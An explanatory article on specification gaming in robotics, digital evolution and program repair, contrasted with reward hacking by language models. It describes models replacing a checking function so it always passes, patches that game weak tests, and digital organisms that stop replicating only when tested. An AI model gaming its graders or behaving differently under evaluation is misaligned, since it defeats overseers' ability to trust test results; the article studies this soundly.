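# Specification gaming in digital evolution and game-playing agents, compared with reward hacking by language models

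## What specification gaming is and the terms needed to discuss it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective set for a system without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Researchers have reported it since the 1990s, first in programs that imitate biological evolution, then in agents that learn to play games or control robots, and more recently in language models. One robotics case is simple enough to analyse completely, and it introduces most of the terms.

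### A robot arm and a Lego brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at Google's AI company DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 simulated seconds, divided into 150 steps. The team could not use the obvious reward alone, one point for stacked bricks and nothing otherwise, because the arm began by moving at random and practically never stacked the bricks, so it had no points to learn from. They therefore used reward shaping, the addition of intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Bringing the fingers to the brick earned 0.125, grasping it earned 0.25, and finishing the stack earned the full point.

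A program cannot observe grasping directly, so the team used the brick's height as a stand-in. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming this was possible only if the arm was holding it. The height was measured at a single point on the brick, and one version of the reward, tried during design, used the wrong point. The arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it.

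*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that uses the case as its main example, gives a simpler version. The goal was a red brick on top of a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the arm turned the brick upside down. The article leaves out that the flip was one of several faults during development. In another setup, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In a third, it would not stack the brick at all, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Once the team had settled the rewards and starting positions, the trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

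The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, it is one brick on top of the other. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that training optimises in its place, here the height of a point on a brick. The *learned behaviour* is what the arm ended up doing, which was flipping the brick. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications. They also explain why designers need a proxy. A learning algorithm needs a mathematical function to optimise, and many goals are hard to put into equations. Goals that take a long sequence of decisions are hard to learn even when the equation is simple, and no designer foresees every situation. The DeepMind team used shaping rewards because the stacking task was long, and one of those rewards contained the loophole.

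This loophole is easy to close. Krakovna and colleagues suggest two more conditions: the top face of the red brick must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Both are obvious to anyone who has seen the robot arm flip the brick, and leaving them out was in a sense an ordinary programming mistake. Krakovna and colleagues argue that designers omit such details because they don't think of them, and that larger tasks have more details to omit. This one example isn't enough to show that their argument holds for tasks in general.

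### What the search can and cannot respond to

Two kinds of search produced nearly all the older cases. An *evolutionary algorithm* copies, varies and selects candidate solutions over many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, give the example of evolving a gait for a legged robot. The computer holds a population of control programs, copies them, makes random changes to the copies, and scores each one with a *fitness function*, such as the distance the robot walks before it falls. The programs that travelled furthest supply the next generation. (Some experiments have no explicit fitness function: digital organisms simply compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves fastest take over.)

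*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action from what it observes. After each action the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the policy so as to increase

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over many attempts. The formula also accounts for the arm that would not stack its brick. A small reward at every step adds up, and a larger one that comes only after a gap has to outweigh what the agent gives up in the meantime.

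Neither procedure contains the intended objective. The designer's intentions can influence the search only through the score and the simulated world, and selection or training does not distinguish between two behaviours with the same score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that game-playing agents that piled up points without getting any further in the game did not know this was undesirable and were simply maximising the feedback they received. Words like "cheating" are common in this literature, but they are figures of speech when applied to such systems.

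Nothing in the search itself, therefore, distinguishes a bad surprise from a good one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to test a learning algorithm can count the flipped brick as a success, since the algorithm found a new way to reach its given objective. They compare it with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move startled expert players and proved pivotal in the game. They place the two on a single spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to divide it. Judging whether a behavior is specification gaming always requires knowing what the designer wanted, and people may disagree about that when nobody stated it beforehand.

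### Gaming, hacking, tampering and misgeneralisation

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward. Specification gaming therefore includes *simulator exploits*, which are high-scoring behaviours that work only because of an error in the simulated world. In these cases, the designer relied on physics that the simulator did not reproduce. Animals can also game a specification. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. It stored litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to exchange for one fish each.

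*Reward hacking* is specification gaming by a system trained or evaluated using a reward. It is the usual term for language models, though usage varies. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a stricter formal definition, in which optimising the proxy must lead to poor performance on the true reward. Under that definition, an agent that gains some undeserved points but does the real task as well as before has not hacked its reward.

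*Reward tampering* means changing the reward, its inputs or the scoring process instead of doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguished interfering with the reward function, such as by rewriting the program that computes it, from interfering with the information that program receives about the world. They thought that the RL agents of the time were mostly not capable of serious tampering. They also distinguished tampering from merely gaming a reward function. Later usage tends to merge the two. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detection methods, lists tampering as one form of reward hacking. In its example, a model has an arithmetic puzzle to solve and access to the file that checks the answer, and it replaces the checking function with one that always passes. This satisfies the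 literal objective without solving the puzzle, so it is specification gaming in the broad sense. Forms of specification gaming can be hard to tell apart, though. The same benchmark classifies modifying a test as "evaluation gaming" and overwriting a grading function as "reward tampering".

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward pursues a wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent kept following and competently avoided every obstacle while its reward became increasingly negative, even though it could observe that reward.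 It had never been rewarded for following in itself. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They do not count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had lost its competence as well as its goal.

Gaming, tampering and misgeneralisation differ in whether the behaviour scored well and whether the system altered whatever produced the score. Flipping the brick was gaming because it scored well under an unaltered rule. Replacing the checking function was tampering because it scored well by changing the rule. Following the anti-expert was misgeneralisation because the agent scored badly even though the rule was correct.

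Not everyone would sort the cases this way. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all of these terms as synonymous or closely related. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents reward tampering as arguably a kind of goal misgeneralisation. This makes some sense, because a system that had learned to seek reward, rather than the task the reward stood for, would behave well in training and go wrong once it could reach the scorer. It is still useful to distinguish a bad reward from a badly learned goal because the remedies differ. Rewriting the reward would not have fixed the behaviour of the agent among the spheres.

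### Goodhart's law

The usual summary of why proxies fail is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but this wording is not his. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the saying from him through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* takes the sentence from Strathern's 1997 article on auditing in British universities.

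The Lego arm illustrates the law. As long as nothing optimized the height of the reference point, a high reading was good evidence that the arm was holding the brick, since bricks do not rise by themselves. Training optimized the height directly and produced a way to raise it without holding the brick. The law is an adage, and it does not specify how much optimization makes a measure fail or whether some measures stay reliable under any amount of it. Researchers began to treat those as mathematical questions only recently.

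### Language models, graders and chains of thought

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with RL, and the score for a written response takes the place of points in a game. Wang and colleagues describe the main sources of that score.

In training with human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model rates highly. Formally, training maximises the average of

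r(x, y) − β · D

where r(x, y) is the reward model's rating of response y to prompt x, D measures how far the language model has drifted from an earlier reference version of itself, and β sets the price of drifting. Unlike the height of a brick, this proxy is not a rule that somebody wrote down. The reward model learned it from examples, along with anything else that reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation here that Goodhart's law gives for the brick. Early in training a higher rating goes with better answers; stronger optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of text that were rare among the reward model's examples, and there the rating is a poor guide. In a cheaper variant another AI model does the judging, and its blind spots pass into the score.

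For mathematics and programming, developers can use automatic checks instead. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs unit tests, which are short programs that each check one thing the submitted code should do. These checks cover only the result, so a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented working receive the same mark. Wang and colleagues note that people nevertheless often assume such checks are much harder to fool than a human judge.

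The *grader* is whatever scores a system's output, whether tests, a program, a model or a person. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Evolved creatures and robot arms gave researchers no such text to read, but researchers cannot take it at face value because the model may have invented the reasoning it shows.

Language models also differ from the Lego arm in that they receive their task in words, so their input contains a good part of the intended objective. The arm received only a numerical reward, with no instruction to stack a brick. Dharna and colleagues explained the behavior of game-playing agents by saying that the agents did not know any better, but that explanation needs further evidence when a language model rewrites a test so that it always passes. Wang and colleagues argue that large models can reason about how they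 are being evaluated, which would make their reward hacking strategic.

The older cases are best known from two catalogs, or curated collections of reported cases. Lehman and colleagues published one, with 32 anecdotes. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind maintains the other, which she and her colleagues put at around 60 examples in April 2020. One of her examples is a racing boat that went in circles for points instead of finishing the course. Both catalogs became standard evidence that rewards are hard to specify. What did these cases, and the mathematics and experiments that followed, establish about misspecified rewards? Which forms of reward hacking since seen in language models had no precedent in that work?

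## Evolved creatures and designs that exploited fitness measures and simulator errors

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature was a set of rigid blocks connected by joints, which a small network of artificial neurons drove. The bodies and the networks evolved together. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best-scoring fifth survived to produce the next generation.

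### Measures that rewarded the wrong thing

Sims wanted creatures that could move across land by any means. According to Lehman and colleagues, he scored each one by its average ground speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking or crawling. Some somersaulted as they fell, which kept their speed up for longer.

A rough calculation illustrates why tall creatures scored so well. Suppose a uniform tower h metres tall topples without sliding. Its centre of mass ends up about h/2 metres to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is h/20 metres per second. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, and it needs no muscles or control. Mutation could also make a block taller by changing a single number, whereas a leg is useless until its shape, joint and timing all fit together.

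The physics and the measurement were both correct in this case. The towers did cover the distance, but average speed did not distinguish travelling from falling. Sims kept the measure but first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. He began scoring only then, when a tower would already be lying on the ground. Later populations shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms, and a few creatures rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Sims presents outtakes of this kind as "bloopers" in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*.

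Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague had to revise his fitness measure more than once when he tried to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible, in a series of experiments that Lehman and colleagues recount. Krčah (2008), *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, describes an algorithm that, like Sims's, evolves a robot's body together with its controller. In the jumping experiments, he first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that never moved. The tower scored well because its centre of gravity started high and the measure did not subtract the starting height.

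Krčah's second measure recorded how far from the ground the block that started closest to it got, so a motionless tower would earn nothing. Some extremely tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better on their jumps, but when Krčah watched them, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. As an illustration, a 70 cm pole that turns upside down lifts its foot roughly 70 cm, ten times the height of the 7 cm jump, even if its head is resting on the ground.

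The mistake was to treat the lowest block as a fixed part of the body, when which block is lowest depends on posture. Sims had scored his jumpers by the greatest height that their lowest part reached. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a pole gains nothing by standing on its head. Lehman and colleagues report no third measure from Krčah. Their account makes clear that the scores alone gave him no warning, since real jumping could also have produced a tenfold improvement. He found the fault only by looking at the creatures.

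The lens over 20 metres thick is a famous case, though its details are less certain. It began with the "monochromatic quartet", a problem set for a contest at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. The task, as given in Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, was to design the best possible lens system with a focal length of 100 mm, a speed of f/3 and a 15-degree field of view, using four pieces of one type of glass. The contest drew 44 designs, and the top five were essentially the same. Lehman and colleagues write that an evolutionary algorithm later beat the best-known designs by a factor of two while respecting the formal specification, but that one lens in its system was more than 20 metres thick. If the design did meet the specification, the specification cannot have limited the thickness of the glass.

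The researchers who evolved these lenses had earlier published a more modest account. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) describes their solutions to the contest problem as only slightly better than those of the human experts, and does not mention a giant lens. It reports an advantage of almost a factor of two on a different problem, an imaging lens that had to fit within 44 mm. The thick lens may have come from another run, but the anecdote's factor of two does not match the published comparison for the contest problem. The anecdote also omits how permissive the contest was. *Monochromatic quartet explained*, a 1992 paper about one of the solutions, says that nobody could call it practical and that the problem did not require it to be, so the human experts were as free to ignore practicality as the algorithm was.

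The imaging lens is less spectacular, but Thibault and colleagues documented its failure much better. An optical designer spent about 40 hours on one version, and an evolutionary algorithm produced another. Without manufacturing errors, the evolved lens performed better, focusing light to a spot about half the size. The team then simulated manufacturing by generating 20 copies of each design with small random errors in properties such as the thickness, spacing and centring of the glass. The spot grew by 300% on average for the human design and by 850% for the evolved one. Nine in ten copies would have a spot smaller than 32 micrometres for the human design and 63 micrometres for the evolved one.

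The designer had avoided fragile shapes out of experience, but the algorithm's score did not account for fragility. Thibault and colleagues were not surprised by the result, since they had not asked for a lens that tolerated errors. They proposed adding manufacturing tolerances to the criteria in future searches, but had not yet tried it.

Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators found a similar gap in geophysics, in a case that allows a stricter diagnosis. Oil prospectors set off an explosion near the surface, record the echoes, and use them to estimate how fast sound travels through each part of the rock below. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, by Schoenauer and Sebag, describes two ways to score a proposed map of those speeds. The direct way is to simulate the waves the map would produce and compare them with the recorded echoes. The other, called Semblance,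 uses the map to trace the echoes back to where they came from and checks whether the reflections line up, as they do if the map is correct. Semblance was about ten times faster to compute, and the geologists considered it more robust.

The team used Semblance first, "with disastrous results". The search returned maps that Lehman and colleagues describe as chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. An expert said that nobody with even the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them as a solution. Schoenauer and Sebag report that the echoes came from an artificial underground model, so the team knew the correct map, and some of the absurd maps had a better Semblance than the correct one.

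A longer search would therefore not have helped, since even a perfect search would have preferred an absurd map to the true one. A correct map makes the reflections line up, but an incorrect map can do so too. Geologists could rely on Semblance because they would never have considered the absurd maps. The algorithm did consider them, and Schoenauer and Sebag saw no way to exclude them within their formulation. *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999), the original report of the case, quotes a saying common among practitioners of evolutionary algorithms (EAs): "If there is a bug in your fitness function, the EA will find it."

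The direct comparison of echoes did not have this defect, at least on coarse maps, but it took far too much computing to use throughout. The team therefore alternated between the two measures, running five to ten generations on Semblance and then two to five on the direct comparison, which weeded out the absurd maps. The best results on part of the model had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three quarters of the area. They took 200 hours of computing, and the geologists found them very encouraging.

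### Errors in the simulated world

A sensible fitness measure still fails if the simulator's physics is wrong. Sims scored his swimming creatures by their speed through simulated water, and some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the first version of Sims's simulator, which calculated motion using Euler's method. This method divides time into short steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant within each one. The resulting error is tiny when a body moves smoothly, but it grows when a body part reverses direction quickly.

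A weight on a frictionless spring gives a simple illustration. A real spring of this kind neither gains nor loses energy. Under Euler's method, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. For a slow oscillation with ωΔt = 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step. For a fast one with ωΔt = 0.3 it grows by 9% per step and doubles in about eight steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they gained free energy from the same kind of error, and twitching faster gave them more of it.

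His jumping creatures exploited another fault. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. Sims fixed both faults, and the creatures then evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The system he published calculated motion with a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly. Taylor and Massey (2001) rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with ready-made physics software, and warned that this software had deficiencies too.

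Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells and selected them for moving across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps by the number of cells in a robot. It used short steps for robots with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and long steps for robots with few. A robot's body therefore determined how accurate its simulation was.

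Lehman and colleagues explain how this led to a new way of moving. Selection first favoured robots that had shrunk to only a few cells, so the simulator used long time steps for them. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the next collision check. (As an illustration, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks at most 1 mm between checks a thousandth of a second apart, but up to 2 cm if they are a fiftieth of a second apart.) When the simulator detected a cell below the surface, it pushed the cell upwards, which gave the robot energy its muscles had not supplied. The robot rose, fell, sank in again and got another push, so it vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

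The team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less into the ground. The same system evolved gaits that resemble an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop, using stiff cells that work like bones and opposing groups of muscle cells.

Robert Feldt's 1997 case involved the way computers store numbers. He was trying to evolve software to control the brakes on an aircraft carrier. When a landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, the software decides how much pressure to apply to the drums. It has to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. That made him suspicious, and when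 he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he checked the simulator.

The winning programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no strain, so the score was perfect. Braking that should destroy the aircraft could therefore score better than gentle braking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator stores force as a whole number from 0 to 65,535. It records 60,000 correctly, but counting starts again after 65,535, so it records 65,536 as 0 and 70,000 as 4,464.

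Lehman and colleagues title this anecdote "Floating Point Overflow", which does not quite fit their explanation. Whole numbers commonly roll over in this way, but standard floating-point arithmetic returns infinity, so the exact fault in Feldt's simulator remains uncertain. They do not describe how he fixed it, but they report that it gave him the idea of deliberately using evolution to find software bugs. They credit this work with helping to start the field of search-based software engineering.

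William Punch of Michigan State University worked with physicists who hoped to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the algorithm scored each arrangement by the energy the model calculated, with lower energy scoring better. The algorithm found a very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered that case.

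The physicists changed the model to stop atoms from occupying the same point. The next run again produced very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. This case resembles the geological maps as much as the simulator errors, because the same formula served as both the physics and the score. Testing a model on arrangements physicists expect is weak evidence of how it behaves on the ones an optimiser will try.

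In the video game NERO, released in 2005, robots evolve during play, and players put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls and over the top, so they reached the other side without learning to navigate. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial software that supplied the game's physics. The developers needed only one repair to close the loophole, and the robots then walked around the walls.

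### When a surprise is a valid solution

Antoine Cully and his colleagues got an equally strange result from a six-legged robot and were happy to keep it. They wanted the robot to recover from damage within two minutes, so they used a simulator to evolve a large collection of gaits that it could try if a leg broke. They sorted the gaits by the percentage of time each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for each combination of percentages. One combination was 0% for all six feet. The team assumed that no gait could achieve this, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air.

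Lehman and colleagues classify this as an unexpected but valid solution, and their classification fits the purpose of the collection. The team measured foot contact to get a variety of gaits, and a robot with damaged feet could well use a gait that doesn't need them. The measurement did ignore the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had turned over, but the team left out that period to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position. Sims had similarly delayed his scoring until the creatures stopped falling. The gait came from a simulator, however, so its value on a real robot depends on whether real elbows would grip the floor as the simulated ones did.

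A surprising solution can also look like an exploit without being one. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a problem in which a program has to forward the correct one of several input signals. The system produced a program with fewer rules than the task seemed to require. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, but the program was correct on every possible input when they tested it. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules, so it needed fewer of them.

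Hodjat's check, which measures the result again by a method that does not share the suspected error, works for simulator exploits in general. If Feldt's simulator had stored the force correctly, the brake that got a perfect score would have scored terribly. If the collision checks had been accurate, Cheney's smallest robots would not have received the pushes that moved them. Hodjat's program, by contrast, kept its score under the most thorough test available.

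The same check would not have caught Sims's towers, since they would also have been fast in a more accurate simulator. They were unsuitable because Sims wanted creatures that could keep moving, and a tower stops once it has fallen. The creatures that rocked forward by wagging a limb were hardly walking either, but they kept moving, and Sims counted them among his successes. When the fitness measure is wrong, then, whether a surprising result is valid depends on the designer's purpose, as it did with the flipped Lego brick. Designers can often judge this when they see the result, even if they could not have written the criterion down beforehand.

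Whether a design counts as specification gaming can depend on its intended purpose. Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a physical, reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did so perfectly. When he disabled the parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts had been influencing it through subtle electromagnetic effects. The circuit also depended on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.

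Lehman and colleagues also count Thompson's circuit as a valid solution. It separated the two signals on the chip he used, and the electromagnetic effects it relied on were real, whereas Feldt's zero force existed only in the computer's memory. But a manufacturer who wanted to put the same design on thousands of chips would have had to reject it, for much the same reason that Thibault and colleagues gave for preferring the human-designed imaging lens.

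## Evolved programs that passed tests without doing the task

Thompson's circuit was reliable only under the conditions in which he had tested it. Evolved software has a similar problem, because a test checks a program on particular inputs and nobody can test every input. Evolved programs passed tests without doing the task, even though tests look stricter than the fitness measures in the earlier cases. A test can check whether a sorting program returns the numbers in order, but we can tell little about how a creature moves from its average speed. Software engineers later counted how often evolved programs passed tests without doing the task.

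### Three ways GenProg passed its tests

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs. Its user supplies the program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. Smith, Barr and colleagues explain in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that GenProg creates a population of patches, or small edits to the code, concentrating on the parts of the program that run during the failing tests. It either deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another. GenProg is more likely to build the next generation from patches that pass more tests. The search stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

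Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. According to Lehman and colleagues, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

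In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the stored files when it ran, and the scoring code gave every candidate a perfect score when the files were missing.

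Deleting an input to the score counts as reward tampering. But the candidate responsible gained no advantage, because its competitors scored just as well, so selection could not favour it. A single chance edit is enough to explain the deletion, so the case is good evidence that the scorer was unprotected, but not that evolution was getting better at tampering with it.

The third exploit got around a limit on processor time, which researchers had added to the fitness function to stop candidates from computing indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program performs no computations. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

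Lehman and colleagues report that in all these projects, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually produced properly repaired programs. An audit of GenProg's best-known results was much less encouraging.

### How many of the repairs were correct

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in real programs, including the programming language php and the image library libtiff. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches behind that figure, along with those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They ran every patched program on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output, then studied the patches that passed to see whether they fixed the defect.

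| System | Search method | Patches examined | Gave correct output on all test inputs | Correct repairs | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolutionary | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | Random | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | Deterministic | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed only 2 of the 105 defects. The last column gives the number of patches that had the same effect as removing one piece of code or making the program leave a section early.

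Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches failed the tests that were supposed to have selected them. GenProg accepted these patches because of a fault in how the tests reported their results. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 did not check the image that the program produced. They checked only its exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, conventionally 0 for success. A patched program could therefore produce the wrong image, or none, and still pass by returning 0. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted, 137 were of this kind.

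The script that ran the php tests was itself a php program, and GenProg ran it with the patched php, so each candidate patch could affect its own grading. The surrounding code checked only part of the script's exit code. If the patched php was so badly broken that the script crashed, that part could still be 0, and GenProg recorded a pass. Only 29 of the php patches gave the correct output on every test.

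Most of the patches that did pass succeeded because the tests covered too little of the program. Typically, only the failing test used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature removed the failure. One patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, the programmers had made a mistake in a check against oversized numbers. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

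Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that only removes functionality. For each defect it patched, it had between about 700 and 1,700 possible edits, which it tried in a fixed order. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. If a system that can only remove functionality does as well as a general repair system, passing these tests is poor evidence that either can repair anything.

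Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. They suggest two possible reasons. The first is that GenProg's limited set of edits may not include a correct repair for most of the defects. Another repair system's edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches. The second is that the score gave evolution almost no guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed just one test, so a patch could improve the score only by passing that test, and there were no partial successes to select.

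This limits what GenProg's record can show about evolution. RSRepair tried patches at random and had a similar record, so the bad patches did not depend on many generations of refinement. They passed the tests and were much easier to find than correct ones. In the jumping and swimming experiments, fixing the measure or the simulator produced real jumping and swimming because the creatures were capable of both. But GenProg's reported success on these benchmark defects consisted mostly of exploits, and little remained once the auditors had blocked them.

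Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues ran an experiment on faulty homework from an introductory programming course, where the assignments were short enough to have two thorough and independent sets of tests. The instructor had written one set from the requirements, and the researchers derived the other from a model solution, mostly with an automatic tool. They let GenProg use the instructor's tests and kept the other set hidden.

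GenProg found at least one patch that passed its tests for 466 of 778 faulty programs. The median patch passed only 75% of the hidden tests. Patches did worse on the hidden tests when GenProg had only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. Programs that already passed most of their tests were as likely to lose working functions as to gain them when patched.

These figures are not as bad as those of Qi and colleagues, but the two audits measured different things. A patch that passes 75% of hidden tests is still incorrect, and some of those tests may have passed before GenProg changed the program. The homework programs were also very short, with instructor's solutions of 13 to 24 lines.

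Smith and colleagues also compared GenProg with the students, who could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but not what the tests were. The students' own corrections also failed hidden tests, and GenProg did no worse. Somebody who misunderstands an assignment can produce the same result, so these failures don't mean that the students were gaming the tests. A gap between visible and hidden test results shows that the visible tests were an incomplete proxy, but finding out why a particular program did worse on the hidden tests requires reading its code.

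The two audits changed how researchers judged repair systems. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that earlier work seldom assessed correctness and mostly counted the patches that passed every test. Researchers now call patches that pass every test "plausible" and reserve "correct" for patches that do what the developers intended.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

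Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studies digital organisms, small programs that compete to copy themselves fastest. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and therefore replicated faster. He wanted to know how they adapt to high mutation rates by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. Faster replication would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it from evolving.

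Lehman and colleagues report that his system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and returned the others to the population.

Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the inputs were always the same in the test environment but varied in the ordinary one. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs, so the system returned them to the population, where they replicated faster than their ancestors.

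Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but selection can produce it without any organism representing the test or trying to pass it. Suppose a mutation makes a program halt on one particular set of inputs. Those inputs hardly ever occur in the ordinary environment, so the mutation has almost no effect on replication there. In the test, the mutant doesn't replicate, so it is no faster than its parent and it survives. If one of its descendants then acquires a second mutation that speeds up replication, that descendant also survives, because both it and its parent halt in the test. From then on, the lineage can keep any improvement it acquires.

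Ordinary competition does the rest. Let w be the number of copies an organism makes in the ordinary environment for each copy its competitors make. After n generations, its descendants have multiplied relative to theirs by

wⁿ

As an illustration, with w = 1.1, a lineage that starts as one organism in a million catches up with its competitors in about 145 generations. The test removed every lineage whose improvements it detected, so only improvements it could not detect spread. Ofria had meant to select against fast replication in general, but he was selecting against it only on one set of inputs.

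His first fix was to give the test the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary environment, so that organisms could not detect the test from its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication at random, only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test and passing.

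An organism faced the 50% risk of elimination only when a mutation occurred, because the system did not test exact copies. Suppose a task doubles the replication rate and a lineage performs it half the time, so that it replicates at 1.5 times the ordinary rate on average. Half of the new mutants die in the test. After ten generations without further mutation, each survivor has more than 50 times as many descendants as an ordinary competitor.

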